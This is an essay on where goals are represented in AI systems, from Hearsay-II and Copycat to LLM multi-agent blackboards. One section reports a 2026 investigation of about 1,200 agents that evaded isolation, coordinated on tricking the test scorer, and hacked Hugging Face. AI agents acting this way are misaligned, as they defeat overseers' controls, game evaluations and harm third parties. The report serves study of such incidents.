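Hearsay-II has entries called "goal hypotheses." A knowledge source named WORD-CTL posts them at the start of a run to set how many words the program should propose in each stretch of the recording. If WORD-CTL posts them only for the beginning of the recording, the program has to work from left to right. In a separate test of left-to-right search, the program got 53 percent of the sentences wrong, compared with 33 percent using its usual method. So these entries do represent goals, but small ones that affect how the program searches without changing what it is searching for.

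Changing STOP or RPOL would presumably change what Hearsay-II looks for. STOP detects whether a phrase runs from the start of the recording to its end, and it picks the output. If an engineer changed it to accept the first phrase that contained an author's name, Hearsay-II would presumably spot names instead, and its ability to recognize words would be unharmed. It would do this inefficiently because the scheduler would still favor long phrases. If the engineer instead reversed RPOL's ratings, the program would presumably look for the legal sentence that fit the sound worst.

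By this test, most of Hearsay-II's goal is in two components. RPOL largely determines what counts as a good interpretation, and STOP determines that the interpretation should be complete and when to stop looking for a better one. The goal is therefore easier to locate than Herbert's, where no component tests whether a can has reached home. It resembles the goal of McCarthy's house, which was stored across three thermostats. Hearsay-II still lacks a central goal representation, because no single statement of the goal guides all the parts and users cannot replace the goal. Shakey's users could do so by typing a new formula, whereas giving Hearsay-II a new recording changes only the answer it looks for.

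### A second blackboard for goals

Hearsay-II's scheduler evaluated each action only by its immediate effects. If a knowledge source could not run because information was missing, the scheduler did not record what was missing and could not raise the priority of an action that would supply it. Corkill, Lesser and Hudlicka (1982) addressed this in *Unifying Data-Directed and Goal-Directed Control* by adding a second blackboard that held only goals.

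Corkill and colleagues started from the idea that every knowledge source already has a goal, "implicit in the output" it produces. In Hearsay-II, a change on the blackboard led directly to a list of knowledge sources that might run. They added goals as a step in between, so a change now leads to one or more goals, and each goal leads to the knowledge sources that could achieve it. A goal is a request for a certain kind of hypothesis in a certain region of the first blackboard. A new component, the planner, matches goals with knowledge sources and breaks large goals into smaller ones.

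The design was tried in a program that tracks vehicles from the signals they emit. Its levels run from the locations of single signals up to a vehicle's track. Suppose the program receives a weak signal early on. The action that would process it gets a low priority and waits. Later, other signals yield a fairly convincing track, and the program posts the goal of extending it. The planner works out where the next signal ought to be and posts a subgoal for that area. The weak signal lies in that area, so the waiting action now serves an important goal and moves up the queue.

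In the experiment, a real vehicle produced strong signals with a weak stretch in the middle, and a false "ghost" track of medium strength ran close by. The program took 54 actions to build the complete correct track without subgoals and 28 with them. Subgoals reduced the count mainly by keeping the program from trying to connect strong real signals to medium-strength false ones. The experiment covered one simple simulated scenario, and Corkill and colleagues described their experiments as only beginning.

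Both versions found the correct track, so the program could succeed without explicit goals in this scenario, but the goals cut the work by almost half. Because the goals were on a separate board, they also kept expectations from being mistaken for evidence. Earlier blackboard programs could look for evidence of something they expected by posting it as a hypothesis, but other knowledge sources might then treat the hypothesis as real data.

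Someone outside the program can also put a high-level goal on the board, which biases the program toward developing a solution in a particular way. This entry meets the test for locating a goal more clearly than anything in Hearsay-II, but it isn't a central goal representation because it competes with many other goals that the program generates from its data. The scheduler weighs the importance of the goals an action could serve against the expected quality of the action's result.

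### Control plans as entries on the board

Hearsay-II also inspired a model of human planning by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, which Erman and colleagues describe. It divides the blackboard into five planes. One holds the plan, and another, the "executive" plane, holds decisions about how to use the planner's limited resources, such as what to focus on next. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, a programmer set many of the scheduler's preferences in advance, after watching training runs.

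Barbara Hayes-Roth developed this idea into BB1, a general blackboard system she presented in 1985. BB1 has one blackboard for the problem and another for control. Some of its knowledge sources work on the problem, while others post decisions about what sort of action to prefer at the moment, such as placing the largest pieces first. The scheduler rates all pending actions by the decisions currently on the control blackboard. Because these decisions are ordinary entries, control knowledge sources can refine, replace or withdraw them during a run, and an engineer can change them when the system goes wrong.

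Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987) wrote that earlier work had shown BB1 combining top-down planning with opportunistic changes of focus. They added reasoning from goals to BB1 and demonstrated all three in PROTEAN, a program that works out protein structures.

Of the three designs, BB1 comes closest to having a central goal representation. The scheduler picks every action that runs and checks the control plan each time, so changing the plan alone can redirect all the specialists, including those that never read it. But the plan is mostly about how to proceed. A decision to place the largest pieces first doesn't specify what would count as a correct protein structure. To find that, one would again have to look at how the system rates and accepts solutions.

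The designers of these systems started with a program whose goals were mostly implicit and added explicit ones because they needed better control. In the same years, Brooks was moving away from explicit goals. His robots had to react within a fraction of a second to a changing world, whereas a recording stays the same while a program searches for the best interpretation. When a program is interpreting a recording, a stored goal helps it avoid wasted work without slowing its reactions much.

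### Language-model agents that volunteer

Recent blackboard systems use language models as their specialists. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi et al., 2025) describes one that answers questions whose data lie somewhere in a large, disorderly collection of files. A main agent posts a request on the blackboard. Each helper agent is responsible for part of the collection or for more general searches, and it decides for itself whether it can contribute, so the main agent doesn't need a description of what each helper has in advance.

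Salemi and colleagues compared a blackboard system with two more common designs on three sets of data science problems. In one, a program retrieves relevant files and passes them to a model. In the other, a controlling agent assigns work to subordinate agents. The blackboard system's success rate on whole tasks was 13 to 57 percent higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. The improvement in finding the right files was at most 9 percent.

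Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, give the board a larger role. Agents with different roles share all their messages on it. The system chooses which agents act next based on the board's current contents, and repeats this until the agents reach a consensus. On tests of common sense, reasoning and mathematics, the system had the best average score among the multi-agent systems compared and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

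Both systems divide work much as Hearsay-II did, but they have explicit goals. In the system by Salemi and colleagues, the main agent has the user's question throughout, though it gives up control over which agents help. In Han and Zhang's system, any agent can read the problem on the board. Replacing the question redirects either system, as a new formula redirected Shakey. A language model can use a description of the whole task, unlike a Hearsay-II knowledge source that converts segments to syllables, so designers have little reason to withhold one.

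### How 1,200 agents came to share an aim

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models set up a shared board that nobody had designed or permitted, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

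The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag," as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could leave messages where others would find them, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

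In the first hours, most of the work on the board was about solving the tasks in the required way, even though the agents weren't supposed to help each other. By July 10, most messages were about ways to trick the program that scored the test. Wijk and colleagues trace this change to a problem that many agents shared. These agents could get the flags without solving the tasks in the required way, but the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would check their method and fail them. They therefore wanted a general way to make a cheat look legitimate. Hundreds of agents worked on this for days, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

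Nobody had assigned this aim to the group. It seems to have arisen largely because the agents were so alike. About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, many had impossible tasks, and they drew the same mistaken conclusion from the same paper. Wijk and colleagues also observed that agents often understood terse messages at once, perhaps because similar models were working on similar tasks. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover whether this contributed.

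Agents then used the board to organize work toward the aim. One agent, which had the same task as the board's founder and a larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began to hand out assignments. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it, directly or through others. It was influential but not a central controller, since other agents also gave orders and its share of the assignments fell from around 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11.

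The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On July 9, the founder suggested that records stored there might contain useful information and asked whether anyone had access. Another agent took up the search. When it reported on July 11 that it had obtained data from the company's servers, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

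Agents could work together on the same attack for different reasons. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the full report, writes that the reason agents gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing infrastructure that the group could share. Agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but thought it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers." The agent that had handed out so many assignments also hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the software in its test. It appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

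Wijk and colleagues warn that this evidence may give too charitable a picture of the agents and make them look more coordinated than they were. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. These readers used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

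A group can pursue a goal that each of its members represents or one that none of them represents. The second case is harder and calls for statistical tests of group-level coordination. Hearsay-II is close to this case, since most of its knowledge sources have no information about complete sentences, yet together they produce one. The agents on the message board mostly fit the first case. Many wrote down the shared goal in their own reasoning and in messages to each other. Some that were running out of budget acted on it by taking part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, in order to gather information for the others. One set up a script that would report on the scorer only after its own run had ended, and reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that this would be altruistic.

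The shared aim was therefore explicit, and the agents stored it in hundreds of places. By the test for locating a goal, no single agent held it. The founder could pass its notes to a successor and the project went on. Changing one agent's mind would have had little effect, but a credible message that the scorer made no such check might have ended most of the research, since the agents would have had nothing left to disguise. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and activity on the board fell sharply. The investigators could not determine why the agents stopped. They included all eleven agents that the analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, but so many ordinary members stopped too that the drop in activity cannot show whether the group's direction had depended on its coordinators.

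## How do codelets reach an answer that none of them is looking for?

Hearsay-II's scheduler compared all the waiting actions and ran the one with the highest priority. Copycat, a program that solves small analogy problems, has a shared workspace much like Hearsay-II's blackboard but picks its next action by a weighted random choice. The actions are codelets, small programs that each do one local job, such as checking whether two neighboring letters are the same. No codelet contains a description of a good analogy, yet over hundreds of runs the program mostly gives answers that people find reasonable.

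The idea of combining many small processes into one decision is older than Copycat. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) proposed a pattern recognizer made of "demons." Some demons compute features of the input. Others each stand for one pattern, such as a letter of the alphabet, and "shout" louder the better the features fit. Selfridge gave two reasons for working in parallel: it is often the easier and more natural way to handle data, and an assembly of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. Pandemonium still had a single decision demon that picked the loudest shout, whereas Copycat has no such component. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) names Hearsay-II and the living cell, with its swarms of enzymes, as Copycat's inspirations.

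### Concepts, a workspace and a pool of codelets

A typical problem for Copycat is "If abc changes to abd, how would you change ijk in the same way?" Almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. Few people answer ijd, which replaces the last letter with a literal d.

One of the program's three parts, the Slipnet, is a network of roughly 60 concepts, including the letters of the alphabet, "successor," "rightmost," "group" and "opposite." Each concept has an activation, a number that rises when codelets find an instance of the concept in the problem and then decays. Active concepts pass some activation to their neighbors. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can "slip" into the other, meaning that the program treats the two as playing the same role. The link between "successor" and "predecessor" is labeled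 "opposite," and when the concept "opposite" becomes active, every link with that label shrinks.

Each concept also has a fixed number called its conceptual depth, which is higher the further the concept is from anything directly visible. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor," which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts lose activation slowly and resist slipping, so they influence a run for longer once a codelet has found a use for them.

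The Workspace holds the three strings and whatever the codelets have built on them. Codelets join neighboring letters with bonds, turn bonded letters into groups, and link letters or groups in different strings with bridges. They also write a rule that describes the change from the first string to the second. A structure's strength depends on the depth and activation of the concepts involved and on how well the structure fits with those around it.

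The Coderack is the pool where codelets wait to run. *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project* (Huang, 2018) describes the usual chain of three codelets. The first, a scout, picks some objects and checks whether there is any reason to build a structure on them. If there is, it posts a second codelet to test the proposed structure's strength. The second may then post a third, which tries to build the structure. Many chains are under way at once, and most end early. The program can therefore examine many possibilities with little computation and a few in depth, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call a parallel terraced scan.

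Throughout a run, the program adds codelets that look for any relationship. Active concepts post others that look for something specific. If codelets have already found several successor bonds, the "successor" concept posts codelets that look for more.

Every codelet has an urgency, set by whatever posted it. Leaving temperature aside for a moment, the chance that a given codelet runs next is its share of the total:

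chance of running codelet i = urgency of i / sum of all urgencies

Suppose the Coderack holds 20 codelets with an urgency of 1 that would all support one reading of the problem, and one codelet with an urgency of 10 that supports another. Together, the 20 weak codelets have a two-thirds chance of supplying the next one to run. A scheduler like Hearsay-II's would run the urgent codelet first, and if new urgent codelets kept arriving, the others would never run. Hofstadter and Mitchell therefore treat urgency as the speed at which a line of work should advance, rather than as its position in a queue.

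### What temperature measures and what it controls

Copycat's temperature is a number from 0 to 100 that the program recalculates as it works. It starts at 100, when the Workspace contains only loose letters. It falls as codelets build structures that are strong and consistent with one another, and rises again if they destroy some.

The same number controls how random the program's choices are, including which codelet runs next, which letter a codelet examines, and which of two incompatible structures survives. Mitchell's 1993 book on Copycat lists the exact formulas, but a simplified one has the same effect. If option i has strength s_i, then:

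chance of choosing option i = s_i^k / (s_1^k + s_2^k + s_3^k + …)

The exponent k increases as the temperature falls. In Hofstadter and Mitchell's example, one of two objects is twice as noticeable as the other. At a middling temperature, where k is 1, a codelet picks the more noticeable object 67 percent of the time. At a high temperature, where k is 0.2, the chance is only 53 percent, and at a low temperature, where k is 4, it is 94 percent.

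*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* explains this design. When the program has built few structures, its estimates of urgency and strength are unreliable, so it should not depend on them much. Mitchell and Hofstadter support this with a result about a gambler facing a slot machine with two arms of unknown payoff. The gambler does best by continuing to try both arms while increasingly favoring the one that looks better. The comparison is looser than they suggest, because each structure in Copycat changes the strength of others, whereas pulling one arm doesn't change what the other pays.

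Simulated annealing, a search method, also uses a variable called temperature, which falls on a schedule that the programmer sets in advance. Copycat's temperature depends on what the program has built so far, so it can go back up, which matters in harder problems.

### From ijk to ijl

Because choices are random, no two runs are the same in detail, but a run on the ijk problem might go like this.

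At the start, the Workspace contains abc, abd and ijk as separate letters, and the Coderack holds only codelets that look for relationships of any kind. A scout happens to pick i and j. The two are neighbors in the alphabet, so a second codelet tests a successor bond between them and a third builds it. This activates "successor" in the Slipnet, and the concept posts codelets that soon find the same relationship within abc and between j and k.

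The letters j and i are predecessors when read from right to left, and Copycat has no built-in preference for either direction, so a codelet may propose a predecessor bond where a successor bond already exists. The two can't coexist, so the program holds a "fight," a random choice weighted by strength. The successor bond will probably win because similar neighboring bonds and an active concept support it, and its advantage grows as the temperature falls.

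Codelets then chunk abc and ijk into groups that both run forward through the alphabet, and build bridges from a to i, b to j and c to k. Other codelets write the rule by filling in the template "Replace ___ by ___," most likely as "Replace the rightmost letter by its successor."

In the last step, codelets translate the rule to fit ijk by substituting any concepts that slipped when the bridges were built. Nothing slipped here, since the rightmost letters of the two strings correspond, so the rule stays the same. Applying it to ijk gives ijl, and the run ends. The codelets that produced the l only had to apply a rule, using a mapping, that other codelets had built.

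### When the obvious answer is impossible

The problem "abc changes to abd; what does xyz change to?" starts out almost the same, but z has no successor. Many people answer xya, which the designers ruled out by making the alphabet stop at z. Mitchell and Hofstadter trace one run in which Copycat found a more surprising solution.

| Stage of the run | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Separate letters only | 100 |
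| Some bonds, and a bridge from c to z | 76 |
| More successor bonds | 71 |
| Both strings grouped left to right, with all bridges in place | Almost 0 |
| The program tries to replace z by its successor and fails | 100 |
| A bridge from a to z, and xyz partly regrouped from right to left | 60 |
| The new mapping nears completion | Low |

The failure raised the temperature to 100, which made strong structures easy to break, and the bridge from a to x soon broke. The program also marked z as the cause and strongly activated it in the Slipnet. Activation spread to "last letter of the alphabet" and from there to "first letter of the alphabet," neither of which had mattered until then.

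After some failed attempts, a codelet proposed a bridge between a and z, the two ends of the alphabet. This required "first" to slip into "last" and "leftmost" into "rightmost." It then made sense to read xyz backward, as a group that runs down the alphabet from z. "Successor" slipped into "predecessor," the translated rule became "Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor," and the answer was wyz.

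Copycat seldom does this. Mitchell and Hofstadter report that on most runs the bridge from a to z either never appears or soon breaks. The program more often answers xyd, xyz or yyz. The run is therefore evidence that codelets can reorganize a whole interpretation without a supervisor, though they don't do so reliably.

### What 650 runs produced

In *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) ran Copycat about 650 times on a third problem: if abc changes to abd, what does mrrjjj change to? The program gave nine different answers. They are listed here from most to least frequent, each with the average final temperature of its runs.

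| Answer | How one can get it | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | Move the last group of letters on by one | 42 |
| mrrjjk | Move only the last letter on by one | 52 |
| mrrjjjj | Make the last group one letter longer | 14 |
| mrrjkk | Treat the last two j's as a group | 49 |
| nrrjjj | Match the c in abc with the m | 40 |
| mrrjjd | Replace the last letter with d | 56 |
| mrrjjj | Replace every c with d, so nothing changes | 65 |
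| mrrddd | Replace the last group with d's | 54 |
| drrjjj | Replace the first letter with d | 56 |

The program gave mrrkkk 291 times, and most people give that answer too. The most elegant answer is arguably mrrjjjj. The groups m, rr and jjj have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, which form an increasing sequence just as abc does, so the matching change is from 1-2-3 to 1-2-4.

*Metacat* (Marshall, 1999) explains how codelets can reach this answer even though "length" is inactive at first. Building the groups rr and jjj activates the concept of a group of identical letters. This makes a codelet more likely to treat the single m as a group too, which would be pointless in most problems. A group of one letter activates "length," and codelets can then join the three groups into a sequence by length. Each step only makes the next more probable, and on most runs at least one step doesn't happen.

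Mitchell and Hofstadter treat the final temperature as a rough measure of how good an answer is by the program's own standards, and they point out that it doesn't reflect how often the answer occurs. The measure is imperfect, since the answer nrrjjj, which they call bizarre, ended at an average temperature of 40, slightly better than the sensible mrrkkk.

### Where is the aim of finding a good analogy?

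Hofstadter and Mitchell write that Copycat's built-in preferences give it an "overall goal-oriented quality," which they find surprising in a system more like a swarm of ants than an army. They also write that seeing a long series of codelet actions as a single drive toward a goal is "the outsider's subjective interpretation." The two remarks are compatible if the second is about how an observer divides a particular run into stages. Someone watching codelets build the group ijk may see a project with a beginning and an end, even though the same codelets also contributed to other possible groups. But the claim that Copycat tends toward sensible analogies can be checked by counting its answers, and the count supports it.

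That tendency probably doesn't come from any individual codelet. According to Hofstadter and Mitchell, it matters little whether any particular codelet runs, because others can do the same job. Active concepts do post codelets that have something like small goals, such as finding more successor bonds. But these goals can change completely within one run while the program is still working on the same analogy, as they did when it switched from successors to predecessors in the xyz problem.

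The runs above count against the idea that Copycat's goal is simply to get the temperature as low as possible, though temperature seems a more promising candidate because it is the only quantity that reflects the state of the whole Workspace and affects every kind of decision. In the xyz run, the program kept working when the temperature was almost zero because it had no answer. On the mrrjjj problem, it usually stopped at temperatures much higher than the 14 it could have reached. A low temperature is therefore neither enough to end a run nor required to end one. Hofstadter and Mitchell also did not design temperature to represent the program's aim. They write that they thought of using it to judge answers long after they had built it.

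All these runs used the temperature mechanism, so they don't show how much Copycat depends on it. A direct test would hold the temperature at a fixed middle value and compare the answers. The xyz run suggests that wyz would become even rarer, because the jump to 100 helped clear away the first interpretation. But Copycat would presumably still look for analogies, just less effectively. Hearsay-II made more errors on the same task when the group working on it removed its priorities, and temperature seems to play a similar role in Copycat.

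The rule for ending a run is a more plausible place to find part of the goal. *Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox* (2020) describes the last step as a purpose-built solver that constructs the missing string once the program has a consistent analogy. If an engineer replaced this step with one that printed the groups in the third string, Copycat would presumably become a program for finding patterns in letters, still able to build bonds and groups. The step makes the program produce a string by carrying over a change, but it does very little to ensure that the string is a good one, since it also produced drrjjj.

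In Copycat, the numbers that the designers chose for conceptual depth, link lengths and the strength of structures mostly determine which analogies count as better. Hofstadter and Mitchell say they gave certain concepts a high depth because they had noticed that the best insights often involved them, and they built in "a strong drive" to use such concepts. If someone gave the letter d the depth of "opposite" and gave "successor" the depth of a letter, codelets would build bonds and bridges as before, but the program would presumably favor literal rules and answer ijd more often. This would change the end the program works toward while leaving most of its skills in place, so these numbers together come close to passing the test for locating a goal.

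The depth values are still not a goal representation. Each set value in McCarthy's house stood for a temperature that the house should have, whereas a depth value stands for how abstract a concept is, and all 60 together don't describe a good analogy. The light sensors of Braitenberg's vehicle are similar, since swapping them redirects the vehicle even though they don't represent where it should go.

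Some of the credit for Copycat's good answers belongs to its programmers if the standard for a good analogy is in numbers they picked by hand. Mitchell's later review, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), acknowledges that the architecture and the tuning of its parameters were "complicated and somewhat ad hoc." Huang similarly complains that the handmade codelets and concepts are adequate for a controlled experiment but would take a lot of work to extend to other subjects. The designers supplied the concept of length and made it available to groups, though they did not program the answer mrrjjjj.

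### Metacat, LIDA and other successors

Copycat keeps no record of what it has tried during a run and carries nothing over to the next. It also can't explain why it rates one answer above another. Marshall calls temperature a very crude form of self-watching, because it reflects the consequences of the program's actions only as a single number.

His program, Metacat, extends Copycat with a memory of past answers, a running record of important events, and explicit "themes," which describe the main ideas in an interpretation and can strengthen or weaken structures in the Workspace. If Metacat keeps hitting the same obstacle, it can detect the repetition and apply pressure against the ideas that led there. Codelets do this monitoring too, so Metacat adds a central record but no central controller.

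Metacat can, however, be given an explicit goal. A user can supply a problem together with its answer, and the program works backward to find an interpretation that justifies the answer. If the answer is mrrjjjj, the program has to find the pattern of lengths, while a different string makes the same codelets search for a different justification. The supplied answer has much the same role as Shakey's goal formula, but it specifies only what the interpretation should produce, and the codelets still have to find one by their usual random search.

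LIDA, a cognitive architecture from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, uses a different central mechanism to coordinate its codelets. It follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, a psychological account of consciousness. In each cycle, which lasts a fraction of a second, attention codelets pick out parts of the current situation and form competing coalitions. The system then broadcasts the winning coalition's content to all its other parts at once, where it guides learning and the choice of the next action. Copycat's codelets, by contrast, affect one another only through what they build or post. The content of a LIDA broadcast need not be a goal, however. It may be just the fact that something has moved, and a new broadcast soon replaces it.

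Huang suggests treating Copycat as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. The codelets would become a learned policy, and the reward would come from quantities that Copycat already calculates, such as how well each letter is connected to the rest. Huang did not test this. The approach would combine the scattered preferences into one explicit score, and the program might then learn to raise that score in ways that have little to do with good analogies, such as by favoring the well-connected but odd reading behind nrrjjj.

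*ARCANA* (2026) describes ConceptSIR, a recent system modeled on Copycat in which the programmer no longer sets the preferences. A language model replaces the Slipnet and proposes concepts that might fit a puzzle. Pieces of executable code replace the codelets, and the system revises both the concepts and the code in response to feedback. Slippage from one concept to another happens inside the language model. Hofstadter and Mitchell could edit the depth of "opposite" directly, but in ConceptSIR the corresponding preference is spread through what the language model learned in training.

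## Does successful goal pursuit require a goal encoded inside the agent?

Copycat always looks for analogies, and Herbert always collected soda cans. Each had only one job, so neither needed a record of which job it was doing. Shakey had to gather boxes on one run and turn on a light on another, so something had to specify the task for each run.

### From one goal to many

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes an agent on a row of five places. On each turn it tries to step left or right. A step may fail and leave the agent where it was, and a step outward from either end takes it to the middle. The following policy keeps bringing it back to place 3.

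| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | right | right | right | left | left |

The policy contains only places and moves. It has no variable for the destination, and it needs none, because the destination never changes.

Now suppose the agent must sometimes go to place 5 instead. At place 4 it would have to step right, but the table makes it step left. No single table can serve both goals, so something besides the agent's place has to affect its move. In general:

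action = f(observation, m)

Here m is everything besides the observation that affects the action. Suppose that, for one observation, each of k goals requires a different action. Then m must have at least k possible values, because only m can change the action when the observation is fixed. Picking out one of k equally likely values takes log2(k) bits. A mail robot in a hall with eight doors, one for each office, needs 3 bits. It needs fewer if several offices share a door. It also needs fewer on average if some offices get more mail than others. For example, if half the mail goes to one office and the rest is divided evenly among the other seven, the average is about 2.4 bits.

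The information can be outside the robot. Someone could lay a colored line on the floor leading to the right door. The robot would then see something different for each office, so its observations are "the same" across offices only if they exclude the line.

An agent with one fixed goal can therefore succeed without storing it, while an agent with many goals must get information about the current one from somewhere. But the argument doesn't require that information to describe the goal. If the robot has a separate policy for each of eight offices, three bits can select an office without describing it.

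Separate policies become impractical when there are many goals. If each of 20 boxes belongs in one of two rooms, there are 2^20 possible arrangements, so a robot with a separate policy for each would need slightly over a million policies, even though selecting an arrangement takes only 20 bits. A planner like STRIPS could represent any of these goals with a formula of 20 terms. The advantage of describing goals is mainly that a description is more compact than a set of policies.

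### Desired situations, tea trays and devalued food

Marvin Minsky's *Difference-Engines* describes a type of machine that appears to have a goal. The machine contains a description of a desired situation, and differences between that and the actual situation activate subagents, each of which tends to reduce the difference that activated it. Newell, Shaw and Simon first studied such systems in the late 1950s. STRIPS fits this account well, since its goal formula describes the desired situation and its unfinished proof serves as the difference.

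The five-place agent fails Minsky's first condition, yet it recovers from failed steps and returns to place 3 from anywhere on the row. Minsky's conditions define a difference-engine, so they explain how a stored description can produce persistent behavior, but they don't show that all persistent behavior needs one.

Kirsh's reply to Brooks is about concepts more than goals. Kirsh accepts that an insect-like robot can behave as if it were choosing among goals, feeding or fleeing as its surroundings change. He also accepts that people can do jigsaw puzzles largely by eye, because a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move. But he lists activities for which the present scene is not enough:

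- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- taking advice or following a new recipe
- solving problems, such as how much paper a package needs
- creative activities, including much of language

His example of making tea fits the calculation above. A tray with three cups looks the same whether three or five guests are waiting, but the right next action differs. The person making tea needs information about the guests that isn't on the tray, so the example supports the need for memory more directly than the need for a stored goal. Advice bears more directly on stored goals, because a hint can change what someone is trying to do halfway through a task. Kirsh argues that whatever controls behavior must therefore be open to new information.

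The test with the rat and the moved water, which separates goal-directed action from habit, is a form of reward devaluation. In another version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it the same food away from the lever, makes it ill afterward, and later returns it to the lever but supplies no food. If the rat presses less from the start, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that the food is now bad. The experimenter withholds the food because otherwise the rat could learn to stop pressing from each new bad meal.

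This test is a case of the calculation with k = 2. The lever looks the same before and after the illness, so if the rat acts differently, it must carry at least one bit of information about the food. Passing once shows little more than that, because a robot with one extra wire that blocks lever pressing after illness would also pass. Adjusting to changes in many different outcomes is stronger evidence that a rat has a general ability to combine goals with knowledge.

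Abel and Ho consider this ability perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon without getting hurt will add stretching to their training after learning that it prevents injuries. Abel and Ho also point out that goals can take different forms, and that some forms cannot express some goals. In reinforcement learning, the usual form is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

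Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and each room has levers A and B. It should use the same lever in both rooms, and either lever will do. Let R2(A) and R2(B) be the total rewards it would collect in room 2 from each lever. The rewards must then satisfy two conditions:

```
A in both rooms must beat A in room 1 and B in room 2:   R2(A) > R2(B)
B in both rooms must beat B in room 1 and A in room 2:   R2(B) > R2(A)
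```

No numbers satisfy both, although a short English sentence can state the goal. Abel and Ho cite a general proof that reward functions of this kind cannot express some sets of acceptable policies. So failing to find a stored reward function in an agent would not show that the agent stores no goal.

### The Watt governor

The best-known argument against encoding uses the Watt governor, a device that controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

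At a steady speed, the arms hang at an angle from the vertical given by

cos(angle) = g / (l × s²)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, l is the length of an arm and s is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Arms half a meter long hang at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it makes 60.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognition may work more like this governor than like a computer. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, move the valve and start again. In the governor, the speed and the arm angle continuously affect each other, with no separate steps. Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed, but William Bechtel argued in 1998 that it does.

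That dispute is about the current speed. The desired speed matters more here, and no part of the governor stores a number for it. The engine settles at the speed where the valve lets in just enough steam for the load. But if a mechanic changed the length of the rod between the arms and the valve, the governor would presumably keep the engine at a different speed. If so, the rod length passes the test for locating a goal, much as the thermostat's dial does. The governor is therefore a good example of regulation without calculation, but a weaker example of a system with no goal that anyone can find and change.

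Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, describes two common replies to such cases. One is that they count only against complete models of the world. The other is that they involve simple motor skills, whereas thought, language and memory still need representations. Keijzer defends the dynamical view and gives the example of finding one's way through a city. A traveler only needs to recognize the few places where a turn is necessary and follow the street in between, which doesn't require a detailed map. But if the routes to two destinations split at the same corner, the traveler still needs one bit of information there to choose between them.

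### Goals that feed a decentralized network

Pattie Maes's behavior networks combine explicit goals with decentralized control. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, treats an agent as a collection of modules that activate and inhibit one another. As in STRIPS, each module has preconditions and effects, and the user sets the goals. A simplified version of the spreading rule is:

```
new activation = old activation
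               + F × (number of its preconditions that are true)
               + G × (number of current goals it would achieve)
               − D × (number of achieved goals it would undo)
               + activation from other modules
               − inhibition from other modules
```

F, G and D are the same for the whole network. In the full rule, each fact or goal divides its contribution among the modules it affects, and the program rescales all activations to keep their average constant. A module that can't run yet sends activation back to modules that would supply its missing preconditions, while a module that can run sends some forward to modules it would enable. A module runs when its preconditions are true, its activation is above a threshold, and no other runnable module has more activation.

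Suppose the goal is a sanded board, G is 7, F is 1 and the threshold is 5. The sanding module receives 7 units from the goal, but it can't run because the robot isn't holding a sander. It passes the 7 units to the module for picking up the sander, which already has 1 because the robot's hand is empty. That module now has 8, which is above the threshold, so it runs. The module for picking up a paintbrush has only 1. If the user changes the goal to a painted board, the paintbrush module runs instead.

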